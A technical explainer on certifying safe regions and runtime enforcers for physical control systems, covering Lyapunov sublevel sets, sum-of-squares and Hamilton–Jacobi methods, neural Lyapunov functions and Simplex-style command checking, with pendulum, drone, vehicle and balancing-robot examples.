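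A linear model can make a tilted drone look safer than it is, because it treats the vertical part of the thrust as independent of tilt. At 45 degrees, a drone with unchanged thrust has lost 29 per cent of its lift. Romagnoli and colleagues call the angle limits fundamental to good performance of their linear controller. They prove that the ellipsoid is invariant using the linearised equations, and they test the method on the nonlinear drone in simulation. A proof for the nonlinear drone would need a check like the one with sin θ above.

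### The sublevel set, the region of attraction and the largest control-invariant set

The region of attraction depends on the backup law, unlike the largest control-invariant set. The sublevel set depends on the backup law, the Lyapunov function V and the level c.

The quantity that stays constant under full torque is now ω²/2 + cos θ + θ, and the pendulum's largest control-invariant set follows from it. The motor can stop an outward swing by θ = 0.5 exactly when this quantity is at most cos 0.5 + 0.5, about 1.378. The mirrored condition applies to swings in the other direction. The table compares this set with the two sublevel sets, in the pendulum's units.

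| Set | Largest lean at rest | Highest speed when upright | Share of the largest set's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| V ≤ 0.125, linear backup law | 0.289 | 0.5 | 33% |
| V ≤ 0.25, clamped backup law | 0.408 | 0.707 | 66% |
| Largest control-invariant set | 0.5 | 0.869 | 100% |

The clamped backup law would keep the pendulum inside the largest set from any starting point in it, because on the curved parts of the set's boundary |θ + ω| is at least 0.5 and the law commands full torque in the right direction. The quadratic V can't be used to prove this, because its level sets are ellipses and the largest set is not an ellipse.

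A plant can break a limit on its way back to equilibrium, so the region of attraction is not a safe set on its own. From θ = 0.45 and ω = 0.3, the clamped law returns the pendulum to upright, but the angle first reaches about 0.535 radians. An enforcer that checked only for eventual recovery would accept this state, although no permitted torque can keep the angle below 0.5. A sublevel set that satisfies the level rule avoids this problem because the whole path back to equilibrium stays inside it.

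Gross and colleagues compared a sublevel set with the true region of attraction. They used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller whose design also yields a quadratic V, on a real pendulum 0.45 metres long. They limited the motor's torque to half of what gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. In 570 runs they recorded 28,500 states and noted whether the pendulum recovered from each. It recovered from every recorded state inside the sublevel set. The states are not fully independent, because about fifty came from each run, but the result agrees with simulations from 100,000 starting states for each set of parameters.

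The same tests showed that an elliptical sublevel set can leave out states from which the regulator can recover. In one demonstration, a different controller swung the pendulum up and handed over to the regulator about 75 degrees from upright, at 4.4 radians per second. The regulator brought the pendulum up from this state, which was outside the sublevel set, though friction stopped it slightly short of vertical. The switching rule came from an alternative estimate that Gross and colleagues derived from the linearised motion. This estimate took about a millisecond to compute, compared with 12.8 seconds for the sublevel set, but it includes a rule of thumb for the linearisation error that they tested only by simulation and experiment.

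A sublevel set can also serve as the set of enforceable states that de Niz and colleagues define for periodic software, if the control period is short enough. The period matters because the invariance proof relies on the backup law updating its command continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for a whole period. For the pendulum with c = 0.125, a period of 0.1 time units (32 milliseconds at a length of one metre) is short enough, because the decrease of V at the boundary outweighs the effect of the outdated command.

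### How long recovery takes

An enforcer also needs to know how long the backup controller takes to bring the plant from the outer neighbourhood to the inner one. Suppose that V' ≤ −γV throughout the sublevel set for some γ > 0. Then V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−γt). If the inner neighbourhood is the set V ≤ εc, with 0 < ε < 1, the plant reaches it from anywhere in the outer set V ≤ c within

T = ln(1/ε)/γ.

The bound depends on the ratio of the two levels but not on c itself. For a linear system, Romagnoli and colleagues give the best value of γ as the smallest eigenvalue of WP⁻¹. The pendulum has W = I, and the largest eigenvalue of P is 1 + √0.5, so γ = 1/(1 + √0.5) ≈ 0.586 per time unit. The check with sin θ gives a value about one per cent lower.

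With ε = 0.25, the inner ellipse is half as wide as the outer one in every direction, and T is about 2.4 time units, or 0.76 seconds for the one-metre pendulum. Romagnoli and colleagues use ε = 0.01 for their drone, which makes the inner ellipsoid a tenth as wide as the outer one. The same ε would raise T for the pendulum to 7.9 time units.

They warn that the bound is in general very conservative, and it is for the pendulum. Solving the pendulum's linearised equations exactly gives worst-case recovery times of about 1.7 units for ε = 0.25 and 4.1 units for ε = 0.01. The bound is longer because it assumes that V always falls at its slowest relative rate. V falls that slowly only in some directions in the plane of states, and the pendulum soon moves out of them. Using the bound is safe, but the enforcer may then plan for a recovery almost twice as long as necessary.

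### Control-Lyapunov functions

The discussion so far has assumed one fixed backup law. A control-Lyapunov function does not require one. V must still be positive away from the equilibrium, and at each of those states some permitted input must make V decrease. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, compares such a function to the position scores in a game-playing program, where a good move is one that improves the score.

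Where the input enters the equations linearly, the rate of change of V has the form V' = a(x) + b(x)u. For the pendulum,

a = (3θ + ω)ω + (θ + ω) sin θ,  b = θ + ω.

If b is not zero, a large enough torque of the right sign makes V' negative. If b is zero, torque does not affect V', but then ω = −θ and a = −2θ², which is negative. V is therefore a control-Lyapunov function for a pendulum with an unlimited motor.

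With |u| ≤ 1, V can be used to show that the region V ≤ c is safe only up to about c = 0.29. At θ = 0.25 and ω = 0.5, where V is about 0.34, V rises briefly even under full torque. The pendulum can still recover, since full torque stops it at about 0.44 radians, but V can no longer be used to prove this.

Without a fixed law, the enforcer can choose among several commands. At the edge of the pendulum's region, with θ = 0 and ω = 0.5, V' = 0.25 + 0.5u. The backup law gives u = −1, but any torque from −1 to just below −0.5 also reduces V. Control barrier functions allow more freedom because they let V rise while the state is well inside the region.

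In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that a plant whose inputs enter linearly and have no limits has a differentiable control-Lyapunov function if and only if some feedback law, Lipschitz continuous away from the equilibrium, stabilises the plant from every state. One direction of the proof is short. A stabilising law has a Lyapunov function, which is also a control-Lyapunov function because the law supplies the input that makes the function decrease.

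For the other direction Artstein showed that a law exists without constructing it. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied a formula. With one input it is

k = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, and k = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting the control law k into V' = a + bk gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The law is also continuous at the equilibrium if inputs that shrink to zero are enough to reduce V as the state approaches that point.

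The formula does not account for actuator limits. At θ = 0 and ω = 0.5, it gives a torque of −1.21 for the pendulum's motor, although −1 is available and sufficient. Later work on such formulas includes *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024), which mentions a version for inputs restricted to a bounded set.

Some plants that a controller can steer to any state have no differentiable control-Lyapunov function. Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. It can reach every position and heading, but no continuous feedback law brings it to a chosen position and heading from every starting state, because at some point the law has to switch abruptly between turning left and turning right. The cart still has a continuous control-Lyapunov function, but that function has kinks where the gradient that the formula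 needs does not exist.

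## Computing the function and the region

The balanced pendulum's function, V = θ² + ½(θ + ω)², came from setting W = I, an arbitrary choice, and solving three equations. With the linear backup law, its safe region covers a third of the largest control-invariant set. An engineer can get a larger region by having a computer search for V. For plants with many variables or strong nonlinearity, the engineer needs such a search anyway, along with a proof that the resulting V decreases at every state in the region.

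### Ellipsoids from a linear model

Romagnoli and colleagues search over all ellipsoids at once. Let A be the matrix of the linearised plant under the backup law, so that x' = Ax, and write every limit on the state in the form ξⱼᵀx ≤ 1. The unknown is a symmetric matrix Q, and the program is

maximise log det Q

subject to QAᵀ + AQ ≤ 0,  ξⱼᵀQξⱼ ≤ 1 for every j,  Q > 0.

For a symmetric matrix, "≤ 0" means that no eigenvalue is positive, and "> 0" means that every eigenvalue is positive. The solution gives the function V = xᵀPx with P = Q⁻¹, and the safe region is the ellipsoid V ≤ 1.

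The volume of this ellipsoid is proportional to √(det Q), so the first line maximizes the volume. The logarithm makes the objective concave, so any local maximum is also global. Multiplying QAᵀ + AQ ≤ 0 on the left and right by P gives AᵀP + PA ≤ 0, so V never increases. The maximum of ξⱼᵀx on the ellipsoid is √(ξⱼᵀQξⱼ), so the next condition keeps the whole ellipsoid within the limits. The last condition ensures that Q is invertible.

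The list of limits must include the actuators' limits. For example, the pendulum's backup torque, −2(θ + ω), stays between −1 and 1 if the list contains both ξ = (2, 2) and ξ = (−2, −2).

This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that interior-point solvers can handle in polynomial time (Sel, Koruturk and Sayar, 2025, *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models*). For a plant with n state variables, Q has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so there are 3 unknowns for the pendulum and 78 for the full drone. Runtime assurance has long used this approach. Seto and Sha published an engineering method for safety regions at the Software Engineering Institute in 1999, and the earliest switching rules for the Simplex architecture came from matrix inequalities of this kind.

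For the pendulum, with |θ| ≤ 0.5 and |u| ≤ 1, the solution is the ellipse

θ² + (θ + ω)² ≤ 0.25.

The new region is 41 per cent larger in area than the earlier ellipse and covers 47 per cent of the largest control-invariant set, up from 33 per cent. Recovery is also faster. The new function falls at a relative rate of at least γ = 1 per time unit, up from 0.586, so the bound on the time to reach an inner ellipse half as wide drops from 2.4 to 1.4 time units.

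The program does not guarantee a useful recovery time, however, because its inequality isn't strict. Suppose the designer tightens the pendulum's angle limit to 0.2 radians. The program then returns the ellipse 25θ² + 6.25(θ + ω)² ≤ 1, and along the linearised motion

V' = −12.5(θ − ω)².

This is zero whenever ω = θ. The ellipse is still positively invariant and the pendulum returns to upright, but the best value of γ is zero, so the bound ln(1/ε)/γ is infinite. Romagnoli and colleagues derive their recovery bound from a strict inequality, but their program requires only the weaker one.

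The remedy is to choose a rate γ > 0 in advance and require

QAᵀ + AQ + γQ ≤ 0.

*Local Stability and Stabilization of Quadratic-Bilinear Systems using Petersen's Lemma* (Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati, 2025) adds a term of this form to its own matrix inequality. In the example with the tighter angle limit, requiring γ = 1 halves the area of the ellipse, so the designer has to weigh a larger region against a faster guaranteed recovery.

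The same kind of program can also choose the backup law. If u = Kx and A is now the matrix of the plant without control, the condition contains the product KQ of two unknowns. Replacing that product with a single unknown M gives

QAᵀ + AQ + BM + MᵀBᵀ ≤ 0,

which is linear in Q and M, and K = MQ⁻¹ recovers the law afterwards.

### Extending the proof to nonlinear equations

The proof so far covers only the linear model, but a short step extends it to the pendulum's actual equations. For angles up to 0.5 radians, sin θ equals κθ for some factor κ between 0.959 and 1, so at each moment the pendulum moves like a linear model with κ in that range. The Lyapunov inequality is linear in κ, so a matrix P that satisfies it at both extremes also satisfies it for every value between them. The new ellipse passes both checks with γ = 1, so it is a safe region for the nonlinear pendulum.

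Takagi–Sugeno models apply this idea to plants with several nonlinear terms. Each independent term doubles the number of extreme models, so ten terms require 1,024 checks. The resulting regions tend to be small. Sel and colleagues enlarge them by repeating the calculation in several coordinate systems and taking the union of the regions.

A cruder method bounds all the nonlinear terms with a single constant. Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, apply it to a two-wheeled balancing robot. The robot has four state variables (position, speed, lean angle and lean rate) and a motor voltage limited to 2.2 volts. Its controller is a linear-quadratic regulator that acts 100 times per second. Fici and Ducard find a ball of radius ρ in which the nonlinear terms are too small to stop V from decreasing, then take the largest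 sublevel set of V that fits inside it.

The radius is 0.0272, so no state in the certified set leans by more than 1.6 degrees or rolls faster than 2.7 centimetres per second. The set is this small partly because the bound ignores the direction in which the nonlinear terms act, and because the ellipsoid is long and thin, so it touches the ball that must contain it only at its two ends.

Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati treat plants whose equations are quadratic, and they include the quadratic terms in the matrix inequality itself. Requiring V to decrease throughout an ellipsoid imposes a separate inequality at each of infinitely many states. Petersen's lemma replaces these with one matrix inequality and an extra number, ε, which a line search can find.

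For the equation x' = −x + x² with V = x²/p, the matrix inequality reduces to p < ε(2 − ε). With the best choice, ε = 1, the inequality guarantees recovery from every state with |x| < 1. The true region of attraction is x < 1, so the result is exact on the positive side but misses every state at or below −1, because an ellipsoid centred on the equilibrium is symmetric.

The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of state variables. Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati report that the method can handle hundreds of state variables, and on three benchmark problems they obtained regions comparable to those from tools limited to tens. For many plants, however, quadratic equations are only an approximation, so the proof applies only to the approximation.

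### Sum-of-squares programming

An ellipsoid is a poor fit for many regions. Sum-of-squares programming allows V to be a polynomial of higher degree, whose level sets can take other shapes, but it requires the plant's equations to be polynomial too.

The method rests on an easily checked reason for a polynomial to be non-negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² can't be negative because it equals x² + (x − y)². In general, a polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when

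p(x) = z(x)ᵀ G z(x)

for a list z of monomials and a matrix G without negative eigenvalues. A semidefinite program can search for G. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not prove that p is negative anywhere.

V has to decrease only inside the region V ≤ c, and the certificate expresses this with a second polynomial λ, called a multiplier. The program looks for a λ such that both

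λ and −V' − λ(c − V)

are sums of squares. Inside the region, λ(c − V) is non-negative, so −V' must be too.

Tedrake's example x' = −x + x³ has such a certificate that can be checked by hand. Take V = x², so that V' = −2x² + 2x⁴, and choose c = 0.9 and λ = 2x². Then

−V' − λ(c − V) = 0.2x².

Both polynomials are squares, so V' ≤ −0.2x² at every state with x² ≤ 0.9. The same multiplier works for every c below 1. No multiplier works for c above 1, because V increases just outside the true region of attraction. Anyone can check the certificate by multiplying it out, without trusting the solver that found it. Certificates from numerical solvers need more care, since rounding can hide a slightly negative eigenvalue.

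If V is known, finding λ is a semidefinite program. If both are unknown, the certificate contains their product, and the problem is no longer convex. The usual approach alternates between them:

1. Start with the quadratic V from the linearised plant.
2. Hold V fixed and find the largest c for which a multiplier exists.
3. Hold the multiplier fixed and look for a new V with a larger region.
4. Return to step 2 until the region stops growing.

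Every round of the search ends with a valid certificate, but the search can stop at a region far from the best. It also needs a feasible starting point, and *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) describes finding one as a challenge in itself.

Putinar's theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist when the inequality holds strictly on a suitably bounded region, but it doesn't give their degree. Engineers therefore raise the degree until the solver succeeds or runs out of time. According to Schneeberger and colleagues, low degrees are enough for many practical examples.

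The polynomial's degree and number of variables determine how much computation is needed. The matrix G has one row for each monomial in z, and a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables needs (n + k)!/(n! k!) monomials.

| Plant | State variables | Rows of G at degree 4 | Rows of G at degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 28 | 210 |
| Full drone | 12 | 91 | 1,820 |

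A symmetric matrix with 1,820 rows has about 1.7 million independent entries. Sines and cosines add to the computation, because the engineer must approximate them by polynomials or treat them as extra variables linked by sin² θ + cos² θ = 1.

In *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026) judged a related polynomial method by Korda and colleagues impractical for the two-wheeled robot. That method computes certified regions inside the region of attraction, which converge to it as the polynomial degree rises. The objection does not apply to every sum-of-squares method. A 2025 study by Detailleur, Wahby, Ducard and Onder, the source of the robot's model, used sum-of-squares programming to verify a neural controller for the robot.

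Schneeberger and colleagues use these tools to design a complete enforcer for a power converter with limits on voltage and current. They describe the safe region with several polynomials. Each one may allow states that violate some of the limits, as long as the states that satisfy all the polynomials respect every limit. This gives more freedom than a single polynomial, whose region would have to fit within all the limits. A sum-of-squares certificate proves only that a quantity is not negative, so they add a strictly positive term to V' and require the total to be at most zero. This ensures that V decreases everywhere outside the converter's normal operating region.

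### Zubov's equation and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Two other methods aim at the exact region by solving a partial differential equation. Zubov's method computes the region of attraction under a fixed backup law k. It looks for a function Y that is zero at the equilibrium and satisfies

∇Y(x) · f(x, k(x)) = −ψ(x)(1 − Y(x)),

where the designer chooses a function ψ that is positive away from the equilibrium. Y approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so under suitable conditions the region is exactly the set Y < 1.

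For x' = −x + x³ and ψ = 2x², the solution is Y = x², and the set Y < 1 is |x| < 1, which is exactly the region of attraction. The solution is rarely this simple, and Fici and Ducard note that constructing such functions, also called maximal Lyapunov functions, remains computationally demanding for general nonlinear plants. If the state has limits, the designer still has to choose a level below 1 whose sublevel set stays within them.

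Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest control-invariant set, without a fixed backup law. Let the allowed set be φ(x) ≥ 0. For each state x and time horizon T, let r(x, T) be the lowest value that φ reaches within time T if the controller does everything it can to keep φ high. If r is negative, a violation within that time is unavoidable. The computation starts from r(x, 0) = φ(x) and solves

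∂r/∂T = min{0, max over u in U of ∇r(x, T) · f(x, u)}.

The inner maximum selects the best permitted input. The outer minimum prevents r from rising again, because a later recovery does not undo a violation. A disturbance adds another minimum over the forces it can exert, which selects the worst one. As T grows, r converges, and the largest control-invariant set consists of the states where the limit is non-negative.

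For the vehicle approaching the wall, φ is the distance d, and r is the closest the vehicle must come to the wall under the best braking. At 10 m/s and a horizon of one second, r = d − 9, since the vehicle covers 9 metres in that second. With an unlimited horizon,

r = d − v²/4

for an approaching vehicle, so r ≥ 0 is the familiar stopping condition. As with the round-by-round procedure, the set for a finite horizon is too large, and an enforcer can't use it.

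Most plants have no such formula, so the computer stores r on a grid. The grid's size limits the method to plants with few state variables. Grid errors can also cause the computed set to include states near the boundary from which failure is certain. The set becomes a certificate only after someone bounds the error or verifies a slightly smaller set by other means.

The method works well as a yardstick for small plants. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) uses it to judge learned regions for a pendulum with the same equations and torque limit as the one here, but an angle limit of 60 degrees. This case also has an exact solution. On an outward swing to the right, the largest set is

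ω²/2 + cos θ + θ ≤ ½ + π/3,

with the mirror image for swings to the left, so the pendulum can pass through upright at up to 1.05 radians per time unit. The method proposed in the paper learned a region that overlapped strongly with the Hamilton–Jacobi set, and almost all of its states were inside that set. Many of the states in a competing method's region were outside it. For an enforcer, "almost all" isn't enough, because it would also accept the learned states outside the largest set, from which the pendulum can't be saved.

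### Neural Lyapunov functions

V can be a neural network, which can represent functions that are awkward to write as polynomials. The controller may or may not be a network too. Once V's weights are fixed, V is a Lyapunov function if it satisfies the same two conditions as any other.

The usual procedure pairs a training program with a verifier. The training program evaluates V and V' at a set of sample states and adjusts the weights until V is positive and V' is negative at all of them. The verifier then searches the region for a state that violates either condition. If it finds one, it adds that counterexample to the samples and training resumes. If it proves that none exists, V is a certificate for the region. If it runs out of time, V remains unproven, even though it meets the conditions at every sample.

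A verifier can draw conclusions about infinitely many states because it works with boxes of states instead of single points. With V = x² and V' = −2x² + 2x⁴ again, V' is at most −2(0.5²) + 2(0.6⁴), or about −0.24, for all x between 0.5 and 0.6, so V decreases everywhere in that box. Between 0.9 and 0.95, the same calculation gives an upper bound of +0.009, which doesn't show whether V decreases throughout the box. Splitting the box in half gives upper bounds of −0.156 and −0.082, so V decreases in both halves. Verifiers apply the same principle to networks, with tighter bounds than these. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, although a good verifier splits only where it has to.

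V' is zero at the equilibrium, so no calculation with a margin of error can show that V' is negative on a box that touches the equilibrium. For a box from 0 to h, for example, the upper bound on V' is 2h⁴, which is positive however small the box is.

A tiny training error can also prevent the learned function from being a Lyapunov function. If a network learns V = (x − 0.01)² instead of x², V increases along every motion that starts between 0 and 0.01.

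One remedy is to build the correct behaviour near the equilibrium into the function. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural term to a quadratic one. The quadratic term provides structure, and the neural term provides flexibility. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then verifies the result. The paper also changes the training objective because the conditions on V and V' scale differently, and one can otherwise dominate.

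*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives theoretical support for learning functions of Zubov's type. Liu constructs a family of networks anchored at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. He proves that, for plants that behave near the equilibrium like a simpler stable system, including those with a stable linearisation, networks in this family can satisfy the strict conditions on regions as close as desired to the full region of attraction. The theorem shows that good networks exist but not that training will find one, so Liu also gives conditions that a verifier can check for a particular network.

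### Why sampled tests are not a certificate

Evaluating V' at many random states is much easier than verifying that it is negative throughout a region, but it can miss small areas where V rises. For the pendulum under the clamped backup law, V = θ² + ½(θ + ω)² rises in two slivers near the edge of the region V ≤ 0.3, one of them around θ = 0.22 and ω = 0.48. Together the slivers make up about 0.08 per cent of the region's area, so a test with 1,000 random states has about a 45 per cent chance of missing both. An engineer relying on a test that missed them would accept a region that the pendulum can leave.

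More dimensions make this problem far worse. In the full drone's 12-dimensional state space, a ball of bad states one tenth as wide as a ball-shaped test region fills a trillionth of that region's volume. A million random samples from the region would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including a bad state.

Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues, in *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, use samples to choose the level of their region. Their Lyapunov function for a torque-limited pendulum adds an energy term to the quadratic function that comes with the linear-quadratic regulator. In the units used here, the energy term is

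(√2 sin(θ/2) + ω/√2)²,

which approximates the change in energy that the pendulum needs to come to rest upright. For small angles it equals ½(θ + ω)², the second term of the V above.

The algorithm starts with a high level ρ and draws random states. Whenever V' is not negative at a sampled state, the algorithm lowers ρ to the value of V at that state. The samples come mainly from inside the current region, so ρ settles sooner than with uniform sampling. In nine scenarios, which combined three pendulums with three torque limits, this method produced larger regions than the purely quadratic function did. It took 0.143 seconds per pendulum, compared with 0.126 for the quadratic function. In 100,000 simulations per scenario, the regulator recovered the pendulum from every tested state inside the estimated regions.

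Demirhan Coskun and colleagues call these regions certified, but the procedure does not justify the word. The level falls only when a sample lands on a bad state, so after any finite number of samples it is either correct or too high. If it is too high, the region includes bad states that the sampling missed. The simulations are good evidence that the regions are close to correct. The pendulum has only two state variables, so a verifier could probably check whether the regions are correct.

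The tests on the two-wheeled robot separate proof from sampling more clearly. Fici and colleagues simulated the robot from 5,000 random states with speeds up to 1 m/s, lean angles up to 1.5 radians and lean rates up to 1.5 radians per second. In 58.48 per cent of these runs, the robot entered the small certified set, where recovery is guaranteed. The figure was the same for the regulator and two more elaborate controllers. Each successful run amounts to a proof that the robot can recover from that starting state, apart from rounding errors and errors in the model. The researchers say they make no claim about the states between the samples.

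Fici and Ducard use such runs to define a larger region. Let f^N(x) be the state the model reaches from x after N control periods. The enlarged region contains every x for which f^N(x) lies in the certified set. They use N = 1,500, or 15 seconds. Membership can be tested exactly, and every state that passes the test recovers in the model. In the slice of the state space they plot, the certified set fills less than 0.04 per cent of the area, and the enlarged region is far bigger.

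The definition gives no formula for the boundary, however. Fici and Ducard tested 360,000 grid points to plot one two-dimensional slice, and the same resolution in all four dimensions would require about 130 billion. Their test also checks only where the robot ends up, so a designer who needs the state to stay within limits would have to check every step.

The test correctly predicted the outcomes of two runs on the real robot. In one run, the lean error reached 0.21 radians after a series of disturbances, and the robot recovered. In the other, it reached 0.5 radians at a higher speed, and the robot fell. However, the two computed values were many orders of magnitude from the threshold, on opposite sides, so the runs are weak evidence of where the actual boundary lies.

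*SCORE* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates rare extremes from limited samples. The resulting certificate is statistical, so it has some chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable when the plant's states in operation resemble the random samples, but the certificate is a weak defence against a hostile controller, which can steer the plant towards the rare states that the samples missed.

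### Comparing regions by what they prove

A larger region is better only if the proof behind it is equally strong. For the two-wheeled robot, the tiny certified ellipsoid and the 58 per cent figure describe the same controller, but the certificate covers every state in the ellipsoid, while 58 per cent is the share of samples that succeeded.

| Method | Equations it accepts | What a positive result proves |
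|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid program | Linear | Every state in the ellipsoid recovers, in the linear model |
| Ellipsoid with bounds on the nonlinear terms | Nonlinear, within the bounds | Every state in the ellipsoid recovers |
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomial | Every state in the region recovers |
| Hamilton–Jacobi on a grid | Nearly any, with few state variables | The set is close to the largest one, but may include lost states near its edge |
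| Neural function with a verifier | Any that the verifier can bound | Every state in the verified region recovers |
| Any function with sampled tests | Any that a computer can evaluate | V decreases at the sampled states |

Every entry concerns the equations, not the physical machine. The choice among methods that cover a whole region also depends on how much computation the enforcer needs to test a state. To test a state against an ellipsoid for the full drone, the enforcer evaluates one quadratic formula with 78 coefficients. To test a state against the robot's enlarged region, it would have to simulate 1,500 control periods within one real control period. Fici and Ducard suggest fitting an ellipsoid inside the enlarged region and using a box-splitting search to prove that it fits. The slow computation would then happen at the design stage, and the enforcer would run only a quick test.

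## How the enforcer checks and replaces commands

Once a designer has proved a region recoverable, the enforcer stores it as a set R, together with a backup law that keeps the plant in R. It then repeats five steps in every control period:

1. Read the plant's state.
2. Receive the untrusted controller's command.
3. Predict every state the plant could pass through before the next check if the actuators carried out that command.
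4. Pass the command if all these states are allowed and every state possible at the end of the period is in R.
5. Otherwise, send a safe command instead.

A command that arrives too late counts as a failed one.

Step 4 contains two conditions, and *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, computes a separate set of states for each. The vehicle approaching the wall shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose the control period is 0.5 seconds, and the vehicle is 7 centimetres from the wall and approaching at 0.5 m/s when the untrusted controller commands braking at 1.5 m/s². The vehicle's calculated state at the end of the period is recoverable, because it is moving away from the wall. But a third of a second into the period, its calculated position is 1.3 centimetres past the wall's surface. An enforcer that checked only the final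 state would allow the collision.

At 4 m/s the vehicle keeps moving forwards for the whole period, so the final state decides the matter. If the actuators hold an acceleration u for half a second, the speed becomes 4 + u/2 and the distance becomes d − 2 − u/8. The new distance must be at least the new stopping distance, which gives

d ≥ 6 + 1.125u + 0.0625u².

The right side is 8.5 for full acceleration (u = 2), so every command passes at 8.5 metres. Only coasting or braking passes at 6 metres, and only full braking passes at 4 metres.

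A disturbance makes the test stricter. If a slope or a tailwind can accelerate the vehicle forwards by up to 0.2 m/s², its guaranteed braking drops to 1.8 m/s² and its stopping distance grows to v²/3.6. Coasting from 6 metres could then leave it 3.98 metres from the wall at 4.1 m/s, but it would need 4.67 metres to stop. Coasting now passes the test only if the vehicle starts at least about 6.7 metres from the wall.

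For the vehicle, the prediction takes one line of arithmetic. For plants with complicated equations, the enforcer needs a reachability algorithm, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could reach. The algorithm has to finish within the period. If it can't, Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the states and commands into cells at design time and storing the reachable set for each cell in a table. Looking up a cell is fast, but each stored set has to account for every state and command in its cell, so the enforcer rejects more commands than necessary.

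### Why the plant stays safe whatever commands arrive

The proof requires three assumptions. First, the plant starts in R. Second, the prediction includes every state the plant can reach. Third, from any state in R, holding the backup command for one period keeps the plant in the allowed set and leaves it in R at the end.

Suppose the state is in R at one check. If the enforcer passes the untrusted command, the test has shown that the plant will stay in the allowed set until the next check and be in R at that check. If the enforcer sends the backup command, the third assumption guarantees the same. The state is therefore in R at the next check and, by induction, at every later check.

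None of the assumptions is about the untrusted controller, because its command only determines which of the two cases applies. Yang and colleagues use a proof with the same structure, but they also require that the command stay the same between checks and that the hardware work. If the checks are further apart, the prediction has to cover the whole time between them.

In step 5, the enforcer may send a command other than the backup command, as long as the replacement itself passes the test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes switching, which transfers control to the backup controller, from shielding, which rejects or modifies individual actions while the untrusted controller stays in control.

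### Simplex: switching to the backup controller

de Niz and colleagues credit the Simplex architecture to Danbing Seto and colleagues, who developed it in the 1990s. In a 1999 report, Seto and Lui Sha analysed a balanced pendulum, and a report by Seto, Ferreira and Marz the following year designed a backup controller for landing an F-16 automatically. Both used a linear backup law.

A Simplex enforcer may see only the state, not the command. It then has to switch whenever some possible command could take the plant out of R before the next check. For the vehicle the worst command is full acceleration, and the enforcer switches to braking when

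d < v²/4 + v + ½.

At 4 m/s this happens below 8.5 metres, even if the untrusted controller only commanded coasting. An enforcer that reads the command can wait until 6 metres. Yang and colleagues also note that knowing the command makes the switching rule less conservative.

The enforcer also needs a rule for handing control back. Doing so as soon as the test passes again can cause rapid switching. Suppose the vehicle is 6 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 4 m/s, and the untrusted controller always commands full acceleration. The vehicle brakes for three periods, accelerates for one, brakes for two, accelerates for one, then brakes to a stop exactly at the wall. It avoids a collision but switches between full braking and full acceleration four times in four seconds. A shorter period makes the switching more frequent.

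The usual remedy is to make the conditions for handing back control stricter than those for taking over. If the backup controller keeps control until the vehicle has stopped, the same run contains two reversals instead of four. On the pendulum, the enforcer can take over at the edge of the outer neighbourhood, V ≤ c, and hand back control only in the inner one, V ≤ 0.25c. The pendulum takes time to move between the two, so the enforcer cannot switch back and forth from one moment to the next.

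The enforcer can also avoid abrupt changes by blending the two commands. It sends (1 − σ)u₀ + σk(x), where u₀ is the untrusted command, k is the backup law and the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 near the edge of the safe region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, consider these blends hard to certify because two conflicting commands can cancel out. For example, a vehicle heading for a wall would keep coasting towards it under an equal mix of full acceleration and full braking.

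A stored ellipsoid can leave out many recoverable states, so *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) supplements the design-time analysis with a reachability calculation during operation. For a pendulum with limited torque, it could verify a region more than twice as large as the earlier approach could. The added calculation takes computing time, and Jäger and colleagues regard the risk of missed deadlines on small processors as a major difficulty for such methods.

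Jäger and colleagues' own design moves most of the work back to the design stage. Their plant is a wheeled robot that follows a path, and the backup controller's region of attraction depends on conditions such as the path's curvature. A single region valid for every condition would have to be small, so they divide the range of conditions into parts and certify regions for each. The enforcer then assembles the region that applies at the moment. It can also choose among several backup controllers, but switching between them needs its own proof, because alternating between two controllers that are each stable can still drive a plant away from its equilibrium. One standard safeguard is a minimum time between switches, long enough for the active controller's Lyapunov function to fall sufficiently.

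### Logical enforcers: choosing from a set of safe actions

The Software Engineering Institute's logical enforcers decide about each command separately. The designer gives the enforcer a map μ that assigns to every enforceable state s a set μ(s) of safe actions. If α is the untrusted command, the enforcer sends

α if α is in μ(s), and otherwise any element of μ(s).

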